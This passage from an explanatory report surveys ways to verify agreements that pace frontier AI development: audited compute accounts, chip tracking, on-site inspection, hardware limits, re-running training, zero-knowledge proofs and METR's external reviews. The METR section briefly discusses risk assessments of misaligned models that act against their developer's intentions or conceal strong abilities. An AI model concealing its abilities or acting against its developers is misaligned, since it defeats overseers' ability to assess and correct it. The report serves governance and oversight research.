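| Internal use of a new model | Almost nothing | Which models the researchers use, and for what |
| Release | The release itself | How long the developer used the model beforehand |

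A limit on release is the easiest to check, but it leaves developers free to use a new model for building the next one.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of switching the chips off requires a full account of a company's computing, because the company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody watches. Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they know about did what the company says, and that the company has no others. Lifland thinks a limit on training runs alone would work poorly, because researchers would keep improving their methods and progress could jump when training resumed.

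In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how such an account could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the time, the type of chip, and the model or data involved.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers, into work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
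4. An outside auditor checks the published figures.

In one example, a company that isn't holding back uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable. Under an agreement, it would use 20% for that and 51% to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a limit of 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than its limit.

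Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry a real penalty. Companies could start by putting the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later move them into their financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves. An executive could still lie, and employees could hide work from the executives.

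### Counting chips and measuring power

Current rules rely on developers' own reports. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but no regulator has an independent technical means of checking that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes this point and rates 20 possible hardware mechanisms, from ready now to speculative.

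Cloud companies' billing records are available now and show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how much power the chips drew. Each company sees only its own customers, though, and a developer that uses its own data center doesn't appear in these records.

Software can also estimate from power use, network traffic and chip activity whether a job is AI training. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer trying to disguise its work. Even 95% accuracy is too low for automatic penalties. If one job in 100 breaks the rules and the software misclassifies 5% of both legal and illegal jobs, about 84% of the jobs it flags would be legal.

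Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal large data centers, including undeclared ones. Training BLOOM, an early large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. But climate simulations also draw a lot of power for long periods, so power readings could raise false alarms. Ansari found no published study of how often this would happen.

Tracking chips may be easier than finding the secret data center they would go into, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could transmit their own location, as a way to support export controls. Such tracking is practical only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and Ansari expects that to change.

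### Inspectors in the data center

A weapons inspector can look for traces of enriched uranium. Inspectors at a data center would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). They can count the chips and confirm that the machines are off, but they learn little from watching a machine run.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require governments to accept continuous on-site checks of all declared chip clusters. If the treaty's technical body could not tell whether some chips were doing forbidden work, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. The draft compares this to the US rule that a slaughterhouse may not operate unless government inspectors are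 present.

Violations are much easier to detect when the owner of a running chip has to show that it is doing permitted work. But the rule burdens everyone who uses existing AI services, which run on the same chips.

### Rules built into the chips

A chip could count its own operations and stop when it reached a limit. Ansari compares three designs. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks with every authorized computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all the data going in and out. Nobody has measured how much this would slow the chip down. The cheapest design reuses the H100's existing debugging counters, but it offers the least protection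 against an owner who wants to cheat.

None of these has a working prototype for this purpose. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years until enough chips have the feature, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. Ansari also thinks it could be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, and that requiring tamper-proof chips sets the wrong standard.

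Of all the proposals, built-in rules come closest to a commitment device in the game-theoretic sense. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "binding commitments", which are rules that owners voluntarily place on their own chips and can't remove for a set period. Others can verify that the rules are in force. A promise has to be conditional to work in a prisoner's dilemma, and in principle a developer could make such a promise by setting its chips to run no large training jobs as long as a rival's chips are under the same rule.

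Some chips already have a more modest feature, a *secure enclave*, which can report what code it ran:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip.
2. When a program loads, the chip computes its hash.
3. The chip signs the hash with the secret key.
4. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

The outsider learns which program ran without seeing the data. But *OVIG* (2026), a paper on auditing AI training, calls this kind of assurance "important but incomplete", because AI software in secure enclaves can still be attacked through the chip's design or the computer around it. A signature also gives no information about other chips, and anyone who relies on it has to trust the manufacturer.

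### Re-running parts of a training run

An inspector could also check a training run by repeating some of it. Under a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data it used between each snapshot and the next. The inspector later picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the computation and compares the results with the saved snapshots.

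A small random sample is usually enough to catch a record with many false steps. If 1% of the recorded steps are false, checking 300 of them at random finds at least one false step about 95% of the time, however long the run was.

The comparison is difficult because two runs of the same program can give slightly different numbers. Chips may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. *DiFR* (2025) addresses this problem for models answering questions, and *OVIG* does so for training. *OVIG* compares *gradients*, the corrections that training makes to a model, and accepts differences below a limit set by experiment, so a cheater's changes can go undetected only if they are smaller than that limit.

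The developer might not want to hand its data and code to an inspector. MIRI's report on verification suggests repeating the work in a data center that both sides trust, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

Re-running a declared run can show that it happened as described, but can't reveal an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding power meters and other sensors. If the declared jobs account for all the computing power estimated from the sensor readings, little is left for secret work. The paper lists two unsolved problems: recognizing code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, and predicting how much power a given job should use.

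### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove a claim about a model without showing the model to anyone. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model and attaches a short proof to a result. A valid proof shows that the committed model produced the result, and anyone can check it in seconds or less, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it.

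The time needed to prove a model's answer has fallen very quickly. *DiFR* cites a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds for the proof to cover one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken about 41 days. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it produces proofs at 110 tokens a second on a single H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. At that speed, 2,000 tokens would take about 18 seconds.

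The proofs still take 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answers, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Sampling would reduce this. If a developer committed to all its answers and an inspector then asked for proofs of one in 1,000, the proofs would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing needed for the answers.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another way to reduce the work. The provider commits to every intermediate result, then reveals only those along certain paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. Checking the revealed results takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. This is weaker evidence than a proof of the whole computation, and the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes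 instead of 183 kilobytes.

Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 15.7 seconds to prove its part of the work on 512 tokens for a model with 0.125 billion parameters, and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, so the time grows much more slowly than the model. But proving every piece of a run on 10 trillion tokens at the slower rate would take one machine about 80,000 years, so inspectors would have to rely on samples here too.

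Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify "AI pacing requirements". For example, the company waits 14 days before it uses a new model for research, and it could prove that an older model produced each answer its researchers received in that time. But a proof covers only the answers a company discloses, so outsiders would still need to know that there were no others.

### What an outside reviewer can see now

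METR's recent work at Anthropic is a good example of what outside review achieves today. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, is low. It bases this on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called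 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), in mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. METR published two assessments based on this kind of access on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

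METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

Greater access gave METR better evidence, but rivals saw only part of it and have to trust METR's judgment. This problem would be worse under an agreement, because the facts that show whether a developer is keeping it are often trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive because they let a developer prove a claim without revealing the secrets behind it, but they suit precise claims about a computation better than judgments about risk.

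METR was also checking the company's argument about risk, not whether it had kept an agreement with a rival. METR can't fine anyone. When it found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, the only direct consequence for Anthropic was damage to its reputation. Still, competitors have accepted METR as a common reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

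### Four questions for every device

A device that holds AI developers to an agreement has to affect what they do, and rivals have to be able to check it. There also has to be a penalty for a breach, and both sides have to accept whoever runs the device.

| Device | Does it bind an action? | Can rivals check it? | Who pays for a breach? | Would both sides accept who runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
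| Published promise | No, it is a message | Only what becomes public | The developer, in reputation | Nobody runs it |
| Deposit | Yes, by making a breach costly | Only through whoever reports breaches | The developer that cheats | Only if both trust the reporter |
| Audited computing accounts | No, but false accounts could bring liability | Through the auditor | The developer, if the law says so | Probably, within one country |
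| Review by METR | No | Only the published part | The developer, in reputation | Four US developers have |
| On-site inspection | Yes, if inspectors can have chips switched off | Through the inspectors | The owner of the chips | Only under a treaty, between rival states |
| Rules built into chips | Yes | In principle | The owner, who loses use of the chips | Only if both trust the manufacturer |
| Secure enclave | No, it reports which code ran | Yes | Nobody | Only if both trust the manufacturer |
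| Re-run training records | No, they describe past work | Through a shared data center | Nobody | Only if both trust the data center |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No, they prove a statement | Yes, directly | Nobody | Little need for an operator |
| Shared entanglement | No, it gives signals | No | Nobody | Probably, since the supplier has little power |
| EWL referee | Yes, if the referee controls the payoffs | No | The defector | Unlikely |
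| One-shot signature | Only if signing is itself the action | Yes | Nobody | Only if both trust the initial setup |
| Certified deletion | Yes, for one encrypted copy | Yes, with the right key | Nobody | No operator needed |

A smart contract that holds deposits normally needs someone to report breaches, but it could check a zero-knowledge proof itself. Two developers could deposit money that the contract returns only if they prove how they used their chips. A developer could still cheat with undeclared chips, so someone would have to count each developer's chips.

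The EWL referee works poorly for AI developers because their payoffs come from customers, investors and the effects of their models, none of which J† changes. A referee who could take money from one company and give it to another could impose an ordinary fine instead.

One-shot signatures might have a small use with chips that run only authorized jobs. A regulator could sign a permit for one training run with a key that can't sign a second permit. But the lock on the chips would enforce the agreement, and chips that kept a shared list of used permits could prevent reuse even if regulators signed the permits with ordinary signatures.

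Certified deletion might reassure a developer that has to deposit encrypted records with an inspector. If the agreement ended before anyone decrypted the records, the inspector could prove that it had deleted them. But a developer can't use certified deletion to prove that it has deleted a model it trained itself, because it has already had access to the unencrypted model.

Nobody seems to have applied quantum games to agreements between AI developers. *Repeated quantum game as a stochastic game* (2023) mentions AI in its closing remarks, but only to discuss learning programs that compete for rewards and the prospect of quantum AI. In their review of quantum games, Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues list three applications: Cold War confrontations, the routing of messages through networks, and scientists' choice of open-access journals.

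### Whether it can work without governments

Whether developers could keep an agreement by technical means alone depends partly on which game they are in. Good evidence that rivals have slowed down could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone would also have to fine developers that break the agreement.

Lifland wants companies to start with audited accounts as soon as possible, as do Dean and Larsen. Lifland considers government support for the auditors desirable but not essential. Several other measures need no new law or technology. For example, companies could set up whistleblower programs and let outsiders interview their staff. These are two of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. The other four are security features in chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, and national intelligence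 work. Each layer is meant to be able to detect violations on its own.

But private auditors can't search for data centers that a company has not declared. Intelligence agencies are needed for that, and for a system that works even against states determined to hide a violation, which is what Baker and colleagues want. Governments can also compel action that rival companies can't. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that the US government could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia give priority to designing chips for verification. And a private agreement with penalties would rely on courts to enforce it and expose the companies to the antitrust claims they already face.

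State involvement has its own dangers. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow useful work and concentrate power, especially if the same device can both monitor chips and switch them off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Agreement would be hardest between two rival states, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now can widen political choices later. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the technical options at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that builds verification hardware, says it wants several teams to develop competing designs and an independent group to attack them and publish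 the results, including the failures.

Until tools for verifying AI workloads are ready, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, as the blogger David (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. Better tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work, which would make a pause cheaper and perhaps easier to agree on.
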